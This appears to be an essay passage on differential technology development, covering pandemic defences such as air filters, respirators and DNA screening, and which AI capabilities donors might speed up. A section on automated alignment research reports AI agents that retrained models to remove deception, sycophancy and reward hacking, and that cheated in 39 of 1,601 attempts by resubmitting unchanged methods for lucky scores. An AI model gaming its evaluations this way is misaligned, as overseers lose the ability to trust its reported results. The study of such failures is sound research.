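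If competition is sure to choose the future when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that none of them comes about. Assadi gives no figures, but suppose there is a 20% chance of a world government, a 30% chance of strong coordination if there isn't one, and a 20% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of having none is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might not use its power well. (These figures also assume that humanity survives long enough for the question to arise.)

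Defence is the only one of these routes that doesn't require people to agree with each other or obey a common authority. For example, the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farming societies lacked ships that could reach them. Distance protected the islanders well, but only until navigation improved.

This gives donors another reason to value tools that favour defence, but Assadi's argument applies only if the defensive advantage is both very large and lasting. A tool that makes attack 10% more expensive may save lives without freeing anyone from competition. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually create an ideal defence by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another, but that is tens of billions of years away.

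Who gets the defence first also matters. Assadi points out that if a single nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world with its own missiles. Strong defences would also protect cruel governments. A world government carries an even greater danger of this sort, because if it became tyrannical, it would have no free neighbours to learn from or compete with.

Assadi is also cautious about how much anyone can do, because if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition will probably fail too. Still, working on coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, and truth-favouring tools could help. Two states sometimes fight because neither can prove how strong or determined it is, or because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Reliable lie detectors, or software that verified disarmament without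 revealing military secrets, would make agreements easier.

Such tools have to work even when one of their makers wants them to fail. The Underhanded C Contest rewards programmers for hiding malicious code in innocent-looking programs. In 2015, contestants had to write inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to seem correct but accept fake warheads. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real weapon. A state that used it could have claimed credit for dismantling warheads it still had.

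## Choosing which technologies to speed up, with pandemics as the example

Donors and governments can rarely decide whether a useful technology will ever exist, because someone else will probably invent it. But they may be able to change which of two technologies arrives first. Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

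The idea has old precedents. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists, a Chinese school of thought from the Warring States era, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Bostrom named the strategy in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought the world probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent governments to enforce a ban everywhere. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since minor violations do little damage, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere after one escape. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other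 technologies less dangerous. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also suggests that public opposition has stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, even without a law against them.

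In a more recent example from biology, some scientists were working towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. In 2024 many of them joined a public warning that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and they gave up the work. But they had been acting mostly out of curiosity, and would have found it harder to abandon a profitable product.

### The gap between danger and protection

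Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 10 years and the protection against it in 16. The protection gap, the time between the two, is six years. If each of those years carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 11%.

A project that brings the protection forward by four years cuts the gap to two years, unless it also speeds up the danger, a side effect called spillover. If the project brings the danger forward by one year, the gap is three years and the risk is about 6%. If it brings the danger forward by five years, the gap grows to seven years and the risk to about 13%, so the project does more harm than good.

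Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, though he thought they could help against natural hazards. In this model he is right, because bringing both dates forward by three years leaves the six-year gap unchanged. The yearly risk could still change, for instance if more people become able to attack. He made an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", where such developments could increase "our" superiority over potential enemies. That exception requires deciding whom to trust, which is the same problem the donor faced.

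Delaying the danger by three years would also halve the gap, but only if the protection doesn't depend on the same science. Vaccine developers use many of the techniques that other people could use to modify viruses. If slowing work on those techniques delays both the danger and the protection by three years, the gap is still six years.

### Three ways to lower the risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, separate risk-reducing technologies into three kinds:

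- **Safety technologies** make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Better containment in a laboratory, for example, makes it less likely that a virus will escape.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the risky technology as it is but reduce the harm it can do. A mask protects its wearer wherever the virus came from.
- **Substitute technologies** provide a similar benefit at lower risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A laboratory might likewise answer its question by studying one protein from a dangerous virus instead of the whole virus.

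Safety technologies and substitutes mostly prevent accidents, because a careful scientist will adopt better containment or a safer method but someone who wants to cause a pandemic won't. Substitutes may also reduce the number of places that keep dangerous material, although defensive technologies are still the most useful of the three against people who mean to do harm.

The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The original version of their paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), added that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, and proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation. The revised version more modestly describes the approach as one way to generate options, which people should then judge more broadly. In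 their forum post about the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledged that the idea had already been popular for years within a limited community.

Foresight is the harder requirement, as Bostrom's own paper shows. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, partly because it could bring defences against dangerous nanotechnology sooner. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also wonders whether people simply classify technologies by what they currently fear, which in 2002 was more often nanotechnology than AI.

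Bostrom also listed surveillance, though he admitted in a footnote that dictators could use it. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. They use the same definition but reach opposite conclusions about one of its main examples.

Nielsen finds existing technologies easier to judge. Almost everyone can see that safer aircraft and fire-resistant building materials reduce risk. This is a reason to start with protections that people have already used and measured, including several against pandemics.

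### Defence that anyone can own

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed his own version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. He described it as a rebranding of differential technology development that puts more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

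He divides defence into four domains. The two physical ones are large-scale protection, such as sturdy infrastructure, and small-scale protection against biological threats. The other two concern information. Cyber defence covers cases where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a bank account, while "info defence" covers those where they can't, such as disputes over misinformation.

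Some of his choices have little to do with weapons. He thinks broken supply chains would probably cause most deaths in a nuclear war, so he values tools that let people live without relying on long ones. These tools are also unlikely to help an attacker.

Buterin also wants strong defence for political reasons. Switzerland gives its provinces a lot of power and holds referendums on major decisions, and he thinks its mountains helped this system survive. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he says he wants defence like Switzerland's, where the mountains protect everyone who lives among them, and not like the castles of medieval lords, which protected whoever could afford to build them.

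Buterin is less willing than Bostrom was to rely on central power. In 2002 Bostrom argued that a coalition might have to use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody, to stop dangerous nanotechnology from spreading before defences were ready. Buterin also rejects the wearable surveillance system from Bostrom's work on the vulnerable world hypothesis, because he thinks central power is often the source of the risk. He wants tools that keep people safe whether or not "the good guys" are in charge.

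His evidence comes from Covid. He says that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, but nobody has established this. He also criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and this claim is better supported. A central authority's mistake can mislead many countries at once, much as a shared source can mislead a whole electorate.

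Still, decentralised defence works only if there is a defence people can own. A household can buy an air filter, but nothing that would stop a nuclear bomb from destroying its city. Buterin's approach suits threats that people can block cheaply and locally, but it leaves Bostrom's worry about other threats largely unanswered.

Buterin has also seen how hard it is to discourage harmful projects without a central authority. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which used "quadratic funding", a way of matching donations so that many small donors count for more than one large one. He noticed that people could signal that a project was good but not that it was harmful, so a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the idea. Decentralised funding may therefore be better at speeding up protective technologies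 than at slowing down dangerous ones.

### Clean air, lamps and masks

*Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 report by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, groups pandemic defences by what they do. Delaying means making it harder for people to get what they would need to start a pandemic. Detecting means noticing a new disease early, and defending means stopping it from infecting people. Three questions help to compare the options: who else benefits from a measure, whether it works against an unknown disease, and how quickly people can deploy it.

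Better ventilation and air filters do very well on the first two. A filter traps particles regardless of which virus they carry, so it works against a disease that nobody has identified, including one designed to evade vaccines. Otherwise, the benefits go mostly to office workers, who catch fewer colds, and residents, who breathe less smoke. An attacker could also filter the air at home, but that is already possible.

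Refitting a country's buildings takes years, but once the equipment is running, it protects people from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone knows there is one. Buterin compares the task to that of the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. Balvi, a fund he helped to create, has paid for air filtering and air-quality monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States.

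Balvi also funds research on far-ultraviolet lamps, which emit short-wavelength light that damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Like filters, they can be used without knowing which disease is spreading, and fitting a lamp is easier than installing new air ducts. But scientists need to know more about long-term exposure and the ozone the lamps can produce. A lamp that works well in a test chamber may also prevent fewer infections than people expect. For example, if lamps halve infections in shared rooms but only 30% of infections happen there, the total falls by just 15%.

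Protective equipment is the fastest of these measures if a government has already stockpiled it. A well-fitting respirator filters out unknown airborne viruses as well as familiar ones. Respirators aren't purely defensive, because an attacker handling a dangerous virus also needs protection. But attackers can already buy them, so stockpiling respirators for nurses and lorry drivers barely helps attackers.

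A stockpile can be worth its cost even if it saves few lives. If a country buys reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers at $50 each, and they last ten years, the stockpile costs $50 million a year. With a 1% chance each year of a pandemic severe enough to need them, the purchase pays for itself if it would prevent at least $5 billion of damage in that pandemic, a small fraction of the trillions that Covid cost the world.

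Each of these measures can help stop a disease even if it couldn't do so alone. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that simulations suggest would have been five times worse than Covid had it struck twenty years earlier. Most buildings have good filters, and people carry pocket devices that beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together, these measures end the outbreak within two months.

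A rough calculation makes the story plausible. Take a disease that each infected person passes on to three others. Suppose 80% of infections happen in buildings with filters, and the filters prevent 60% of those. Suppose also that 60% of people follow the advice about masks and testing, which cuts the infections they cause by 70%. If the disease starts with 100 cases and immunity plays no part, the results are:

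| | People infected by each case | New cases after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.0 | 5.9 million |
| Filters only | 1.56 | 8,500 |
| Masks and testing only | 1.74 | 25,000 |
| Both | 0.90 | 37 |

The two measures end the outbreak only when combined. Nobody has to find the attacker, if there is one, or force everyone to obey. These figures apply only to airborne diseases, and filters in offices and schools can't stop people from infecting their families at home.

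### Detecting a disease and making a vaccine

If cases double every week, noticing an outbreak three weeks earlier means facing an eighth as many cases. One way to notice sooner is to look for viruses in sewage. Tests for known diseases would miss a new one, but a system that reads all the genetic material in each sample and looks for anything becoming more common could catch it. A network of these systems takes years to build, but can then give a warning within days or weeks.

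Governments could also use early detection systems to watch their citizens. Sewage from a whole district reveals little about any one person, but data from phones and personal testers could reveal a lot. Buterin hopes that cryptography will let people contribute health data without exposing it. Early detection saves lives only if a response follows, so its value depends on having masks, tests or vaccines ready.

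A vaccine platform is a standard way of making vaccines in which developers keep most of the design and change only the part that matches the virus. Platforms can therefore help against previously unknown diseases, but only after someone has identified the virus. They may also fail against some viruses. Scientists identified HIV in the 1980s and still have no licensed vaccine for it.

In 2020, about eleven months passed between the publication of the Covid virus's genome and the first authorisations of vaccines based on it. Buterin would like people worldwide to have access to a vaccine or similar protection less than a month after a pandemic starts. That speed would prevent a great many infections. If 1,000 people have a disease and the number doubles every week, about 20,000 have it after 30 days and 20 million after 100.

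Clean air makes a slow vaccine more useful. If filters lengthen the doubling time from one week to two, 1,000 cases grow to about 140,000 in 100 days instead of 20 million. A donor therefore has reason to fund both, but if she can pay for only one, air quality has the advantage of working before anyone has identified the virus.

Vaccines also have offensive uses. Nielsen mentions that a state could withhold a vaccine from its enemies, as well as accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox, relying on their own side's greater immunity. A government could try something similar by secretly vaccinating its people before releasing a disease. Nielsen still tends to think that vaccines are clearly defensive overall, and faster platforms strengthen his case. If the victims need a month to make their own vaccine instead of a year, vaccinating first gives the attacker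 much less of an advantage.

Balvi insists that the projects it funds be open source, so that anyone can inspect and copy them. Buterin argues that keeping vaccines proprietary has reduced public trust in the companies that make them, and a state can't easily withhold a vaccine that every modern hospital can make. But publishing general laboratory methods also teaches skills that people can use for other purposes. A recipe for one finished vaccine probably teaches few such skills, but a complete guide to engineering viruses teaches many, even if its author wrote it for vaccine makers.

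### Screening orders and studying dangerous viruses

Companies make DNA to order for researchers. Buterin wrote in 2023 that a customer could design a genetic sequence and have it delivered within five days. Under DNA synthesis screening, the company checks before making the DNA whether the sequence resembles one known to be dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

Screening gives attackers very little, though a leaked list of dangerous sequences could help them. Companies can adopt screening quickly because it is mostly software and staff time. But it can't reliably recognise a danger that nobody has described.

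Screening also needs almost every company to take part. If 95 of 100 companies screen their orders, a careless customer who picks one at random has a 95% chance of being screened, but a determined attacker will look for one of the other five. Screening therefore works best when governments impose the same rule on every company. Buterin would have to accept some central authority, which fits awkwardly with his philosophy, or give up an inexpensive protection.

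The value of screening depends on how many people could use the DNA once they had it. AI might increase that number by helping beginners through laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to language models or only to the internet. About 5.2% of those with language models completed the laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

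Those percentages are roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out a large effect. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of newer ones seems to have appeared by October 2026. The trial is decent evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, since over 90% of both groups failed. But a small increase in the success rate could still matter if many people used the models. Screening would then be more valuable, because more people would lack only the materials.

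Unlike clean air, research on dangerous pathogens helps attackers more than defenders. Some scientists look for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic, or modify viruses to learn what would make them spread, hoping to prepare vaccines in advance. Esvelt worries that once scientists identify such a virus, everyone with the right skills will know how to start a pandemic. He has proposed a treaty against experiments that identify these viruses, modelled on nuclear test bans.

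If a virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million people, it will kill an average of 10,000 people a year. Suppose research on the virus leads to a vaccine that would halve the deaths, saving 5,000 lives a year, but publishing the research also lets 1,000 people make the virus. If each of them has a one in a million chance per year of releasing it, on purpose or by accident, together they add another 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic, which would kill 5 million people even with the vaccine. The average is then 10,000 deaths a year, the same as without the research.

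If 10,000 people could make the virus, the average would rise to about 55,000. These figures are invented, and a better vaccine or more limited publication would make them more favorable. But research can't prevent more deaths than natural pandemics would cause, while the harm grows with the number of people who can use the result.

Buterin credits recent research on how diseases spread with showing that airborne transmission is the most important kind to guard against. That knowledge helps engineers choose filters and gives an attacker much less than a list of promising viruses would. Governments should therefore judge individual experiments rather than virology as a whole. Buterin's warning about AI regulation also applies here: governments tend to exempt their own militaries, which have a record of dangerous biological work.

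| | Who else gains | Unknown diseases | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Almost everyone who uses the building, attackers very little | Yes, if airborne | Years to install, then immediate |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Much the same as clean air | Probably, if airborne | Quick to fit, but needs more testing and manufacturing |
| Protective equipment | People who handle pathogens, but they can already buy it | Yes, if it blocks the route of infection | Days from a stockpile |
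| Early detection | Possibly governments that want to monitor people | Yes, if it looks beyond a list | Years to build, then days or weeks |
| DNA synthesis screening | Attackers, slightly, if the list leaks | Poor | Months, but needs nearly every company |
| Vaccine platforms | States that could withhold a vaccine, and people learning laboratory skills | Often, after someone identifies the virus | Weeks or months after that |
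| Finding or modifying dangerous viruses | Anyone able to use the results | Only the ones it finds | Results spread at once, vaccines come later |

Clean air and stockpiled respirators look like the safest investments on this comparison because they have little spillover and work against unexpected diseases. Vaccine platforms have more spillover but can end a pandemic that masks and filters only slow down. Screening is worth having because it is cheap and might prevent an outbreak, though depending on it would be unwise.

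### Why markets provide too little protection

Nielsen explains why building owners haven't already bought clean air if it is such a good investment. Markets provide safety well when the danger is immediate, obvious and falls on the customer. He recalls that three planes of the first commercial jet airliner model, the de Havilland Comet, crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. He calls this kind of feedback a "safety loop".

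Refrigerators show the loop both working and failing. Early models used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers made kitchens safer by replacing it with chemicals called CFCs. But CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, and no customer could tell that their own refrigerator was contributing. Phasing them out took an international agreement.

Pandemic protection resembles the ozone layer more than the Comet. Imagine a restaurant that could install filters for $1,000 a year and prevent $3,000 worth of illness. Only $300 goes to the owner, through fewer sick days among the staff. The rest goes to the customers and to people they would have infected later. The owner sensibly declines, and a city with 10,000 such restaurants misses out on $20 million a year in benefits, after subtracting the cost of the filters. The problem is worse for pandemics because they are rare, so an owner who skips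 the filters will probably see no bad result for decades.

Economists usually propose taxing risky activities, but Nielsen notes that such taxes are difficult to set when harm is hard to measure. Esvelt suggests making those who do risky research liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. A laboratory would then have to count the danger to outsiders as one of its own costs. However, no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, and someone planning an attack wouldn't buy a policy. Governments can also pay for protection directly or require it in building codes, as they do with fire safety.

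Buterin would like to fund such public goods without giving officials too much control. He admits in *d/acc* that quadratic funding has turned into a popularity contest, in which projects have to campaign and unglamorous work gets nothing. Work on air filters is especially unglamorous. People are also bad at judging the size of a benefit. In a study he cites, people offered roughly $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

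Under his latest proposal, "deep funding", jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models compete to fill in the remaining comparisons, and the jurors' answers determine how much weight each model gets. This might reduce the effect of popularity. But jurors can most easily compare contributions to something that has already happened, and the benefit of pandemic defence is that a disaster doesn't happen.

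In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen treats supplying enough safety as a recurring problem for civilisation that goes well beyond AI. This matters to donors because a promising vaccine platform may attract investors anyway, so a donor's money might only bring it forward by a few weeks. The same money could pay for a trial that no company would have run, such as a test of air filters in schools.

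### Who decides what counts as defensive

Someone still has to decide which projects to fund. Buterin accepts in *My techno-optimism* that some technologies could count as either offensive or defensive, and that their roles may change over time. He compares the concept of defence to that of freedom. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom or the services they pay for increase it, but few conclude that the concept is useless.

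Funders have to choose which technologies to speed up, but people disagree about which ones are defensive. Nielsen has heard well-informed people say that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, and others say that they are "obviously" offensive. Similarly, some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom has warned against forms that would let individuals alter the climate by themselves. If funders classify such a technology wrongly, they could increase the risk they meant to reduce.

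Nielsen recommends that people from different backgrounds evaluate each line of work independently, and repeat the evaluation as the work develops. He also suggests studying which past technologies had surprising effects, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. For pandemics, evaluators could ask who will be able to do something new if a project succeeds and what its researchers will publish, which are narrower questions than whether the project is "defensive". If a vaccine programme begins by testing existing viruses and its researchers later propose modifying them, the programme should face a new review.

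He also questions the whole approach because it assumes that the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology. This assumption gives more influence to people who build things. A committee of engineers comparing filters with vaccines may never consider paid sick leave, which lets people with an infectious disease stay at home. Sick leave works against unknown diseases, doesn't help attackers, and requires no new technology.

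## Choosing which AI capabilities to speed up

AI may soon do much of the research behind other technologies, so the order in which different uses of AI arrive could affect many dangers and protections at once. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) regard rapid AI progress as the largest source of existential risk today, but they think some uses of AI could lower that risk. They want people to speed up work on those uses instead of waiting for companies to develop them.

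They put the most promising applications into three groups. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, help people work out what is true. Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements and keep them, for example by checking that a country is obeying a treaty. Risk-targeted applications deal with a particular danger, for instance by doing safety research, protecting a company's secrets or watching for new viruses. People facing a threat have to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out, and each kind of application helps with one of these steps.

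Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now. They think more than half could sensibly do so once such applications matter a great deal.

### Bringing one application forward

Better learning algorithms usually improve AI in general, so they are a poor way to speed up one application without speeding up others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend four methods that are more selective.

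A donor can speed up a chosen AI capability by paying for data and tests. For example, she could fund a collection of documented mistakes to develop AI that helps leaders avoid disastrous decisions. Tests speed up progress because developers can train a system to score well on them. That training may also make the system better at other things, and a good test for this purpose keeps that spillover small.

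She can also fund scaffolding, software built around a model to help it with a particular task. The next model may make the scaffolding unnecessary, but the scaffolding could still be worth having if it helps during a critical few months.

Another method is to persuade companies and governments to devote more computing power to protective uses. As AI takes over more research, deciding what to study will increasingly mean deciding how to allocate computing power.

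The last method is to remove obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a confusing interface or a lack of trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. The rules had to change before a better model could help them.

Effort to speed up an AI capability is wasted if companies would have built the same thing a week later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the speed-up may be only weeks or months for obviously profitable applications, but think it could be years for ones that are hard to imagine or sell. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that later AI may easily redo whatever people build today, much as deep learning made older translation software obsolete. It therefore favours uses that markets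 neglect, and good datasets over software that fits only one model.

### When a few months matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even small shifts in timing could be crucial, because a protection could then arrive before the danger it guards against. The risk can be calculated as it is for pandemics, but in months instead of years. For example, if a protection arrives six months after the danger, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% each month until then, the total risk is about 11%.

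Suppose a danger would arrive g months before the protection against it. If a project brings the protection forward by a months and its spillover brings the danger forward by b months, the new gap is n = g − a + b. With a monthly chance of catastrophe h, the risk over the gap is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, or zero if the protection arrives first. So as long as there is a gap to close, the project lowers the risk if a is greater than b and raises it if b is greater than a. Both a and b include only changes that the project causes, so if a company would have released the same protection two months later anyway, a is 2.

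How much it matters to reverse the order depends on how quickly someone is likely to exploit the danger:

| Monthly chance of catastrophe | Six-month gap | Three-month gap | One-month gap | Protection first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 27% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 88% | 66% | 30% | 0% |

At a risk of 2% a month, each month saved lowers the total risk by about the same amount, and there is no extra benefit when the protection overtakes the danger. At 30% a month, closing the first half of the gap lowers the total risk by about 22 percentage points, and closing the second half lowers it by 66. The order in which the danger and the protection arrive therefore matters most for dangers that someone will exploit almost at once.

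The condition is stricter when spillover affects several dangers. Suppose five equally serious dangers each have a six-month gap, and a project brings all five forward by one month. If it also brings one protection forward by four months, that gap shrinks to three months, but the other four grow to seven. The total rises from 30 months to 31, so the project does slightly more harm than good. It would have to bring that protection forward by more than five months to be worthwhile.

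In its appendices, Forethought addresses the worry about spillover by separating applications peripheral to AI progress from those close to it. A negotiation tool might attract investment to AI, which would speed it up, or draw talented people away from more central work, which would slow it down. Either effect is probably small. For tools that automate research, spillover could be substantial, and Forethought says people should weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the preparation they would lose. That is the right comparison, but to make it a donor has to estimate b, which nobody has a reliable way to measure.

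### The parts that AI can't speed up

Spillover is unlikely to bring every danger and every protection forward equally, so the gaps between them will probably change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Human decisions and official schedules may hardly speed up at all.

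In one thought experiment, the past century's technology and events are compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people still think at their normal speed, it is as if everyone in the original century had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 24 months of computer-based research, while the protection against it requires 12 months of computer-based research and then 12 months of human trials. At today's speed, they arrive together. If AI makes the research ten times faster but the trials take as long as before, the capability arrives after 2.4 months and the protection after 13.2. At a risk of 2% a month, the gap of almost 11 months carries a total risk of about 20%.

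Donors should therefore pay particular attention to the slow parts of a protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators met to consider the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Governments can change a rule like that before an emergency and start negotiating a treaty years before they need it.

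### AI that does safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that if AI could do this research early enough, a task that had looked impossible in the time available might become possible with enough compute.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents acting as researchers could retrain smaller models to correct ten known faults. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

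For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and shared it with all five agents, and then the agent tried again.

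The study scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, averaged across three to five tests in a way that penalised uneven progress. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and a method that made no progress on one would score zero. The study also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

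The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150.

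*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

Chen and colleagues also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies may want in future. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison may overstate how well Sonnet did, because it was trying to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced these figures.

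The study is good evidence that AI can fix faults that people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can fix faults that nobody has noticed or that are too rare to test for. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but a more devious agent might have hidden it better.

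Spillover is a serious concern because the agents' routine of reading, proposing, training and scoring would work just as well with tests of hacking ability in place of tests of honesty. But AI companies have strong reasons to automate that kind of research without a donor's help, so a safety project may add little to what they would do anyway.

The larger problem is that automation may speed up work on capabilities, including ones useful for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, much more than work on alignment. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* says this is likely, and Chen and colleagues share part of the worry. Their experiments took half an hour each, but some faults may appear only when an AI works for days, and feedback on capability is easier to get.

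If safety research is harder to automate than capability research, a company could partly compensate by giving safety a larger share of its compute. Suppose it devotes 10% of its research effort to safety, and automation makes safety research four times as productive and capability research ten times as productive. To keep the original ratio of safety output to capability output, it would have to raise safety's share to about 22%.

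### Forecasts that both sides believe

Forecasting favours truth because events eventually show which forecasts were right. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting without much risk of rewarding answers that merely sound good. Researchers can test a forecasting method by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that expert human forecasters still outperformed the best language models, but expected AI to overtake the experts.

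Accurate forecasts could prevent some wars. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each 20. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects to gain 55 by fighting. No division of the territory can give both 55, so they fight. If both trust a forecast that puts their chances at 60% and 40%, they expect to gain 40 and 20 from fighting, and many peaceful divisions would leave both better off.

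The same forecast could encourage an aggressor who had underestimated its chances. Forecasting helps people carry out whatever plans they have, so it does not inherently favour defence. It does the most good when rivals share it. Traders and companies will pay for better forecasts, so a donor can probably make more difference on questions with no paying customer, such as the chance that a new technology will help terrorists.

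Automated research also changes who can build tools that help people find the truth. Building a good system for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible people tend to have more of both. If AI can supply these, builders will mainly need compute, which is "more symmetrically available". The tool may still favour the truth, but responsible people will lose their advantage in building it.

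People may also keep using whichever tool they trusted first, even if it doesn't deserve their trust, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought concludes that good tools should come early and that outsiders should be able to inspect them. An early tool with a hidden agenda would benefit from the same loyalty, so being early helps only if people can tell good tools from ones with hidden agendas.

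### Agreements and conspiracies

MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but a ban is very hard to verify. An AI inspector might examine a laboratory and report only whether it had found a weapon, without revealing any other secrets. Each government would first have to make sure its rival hadn't tampered with the inspector. The winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write malicious code that looks innocent, showed why this check is needed.

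Verification helps people who intend to keep an agreement and hurts those who intend to break it, so it looks like one of the better capabilities to speed up. It has little obvious connection to making AI more capable, and few private customers need tools for checking treaty compliance. Its main danger is that a government could use the same technology to spy on its own citizens. A device that recognises only nuclear warheads is safer in this respect than a system that can search everyone's messages.

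Negotiation tools are harder to judge. An AI delegate could learn a country's secret limits, bargain with another country's delegate and then forget everything except the deal. It could also examine far more possible agreements than human diplomats have time for. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense.

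Suppose a general planning a coup needs 20 officers, and each one he approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody reports him is about 12%. If a confidential system revealed the plot only to officers who had already shown they were willing to join, the chance of a report might fall to 1% per officer, and the chance that nobody reports him would rise to 82%. Dissidents under a dictatorship could use the same system, so it favours people who need secrecy to cooperate, whatever their aims.

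Tools for making binding commitments carry further risks. Two countries could program their automated armies to obey a treaty, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the arrangement might last indefinitely even if both came to regret it. Someone could also use the technology to make an irrevocable threat. A donor funding these tools would do well to insist on expiry dates and start with agreements that many parties can see and join.

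### Speeding up protection or slowing down danger

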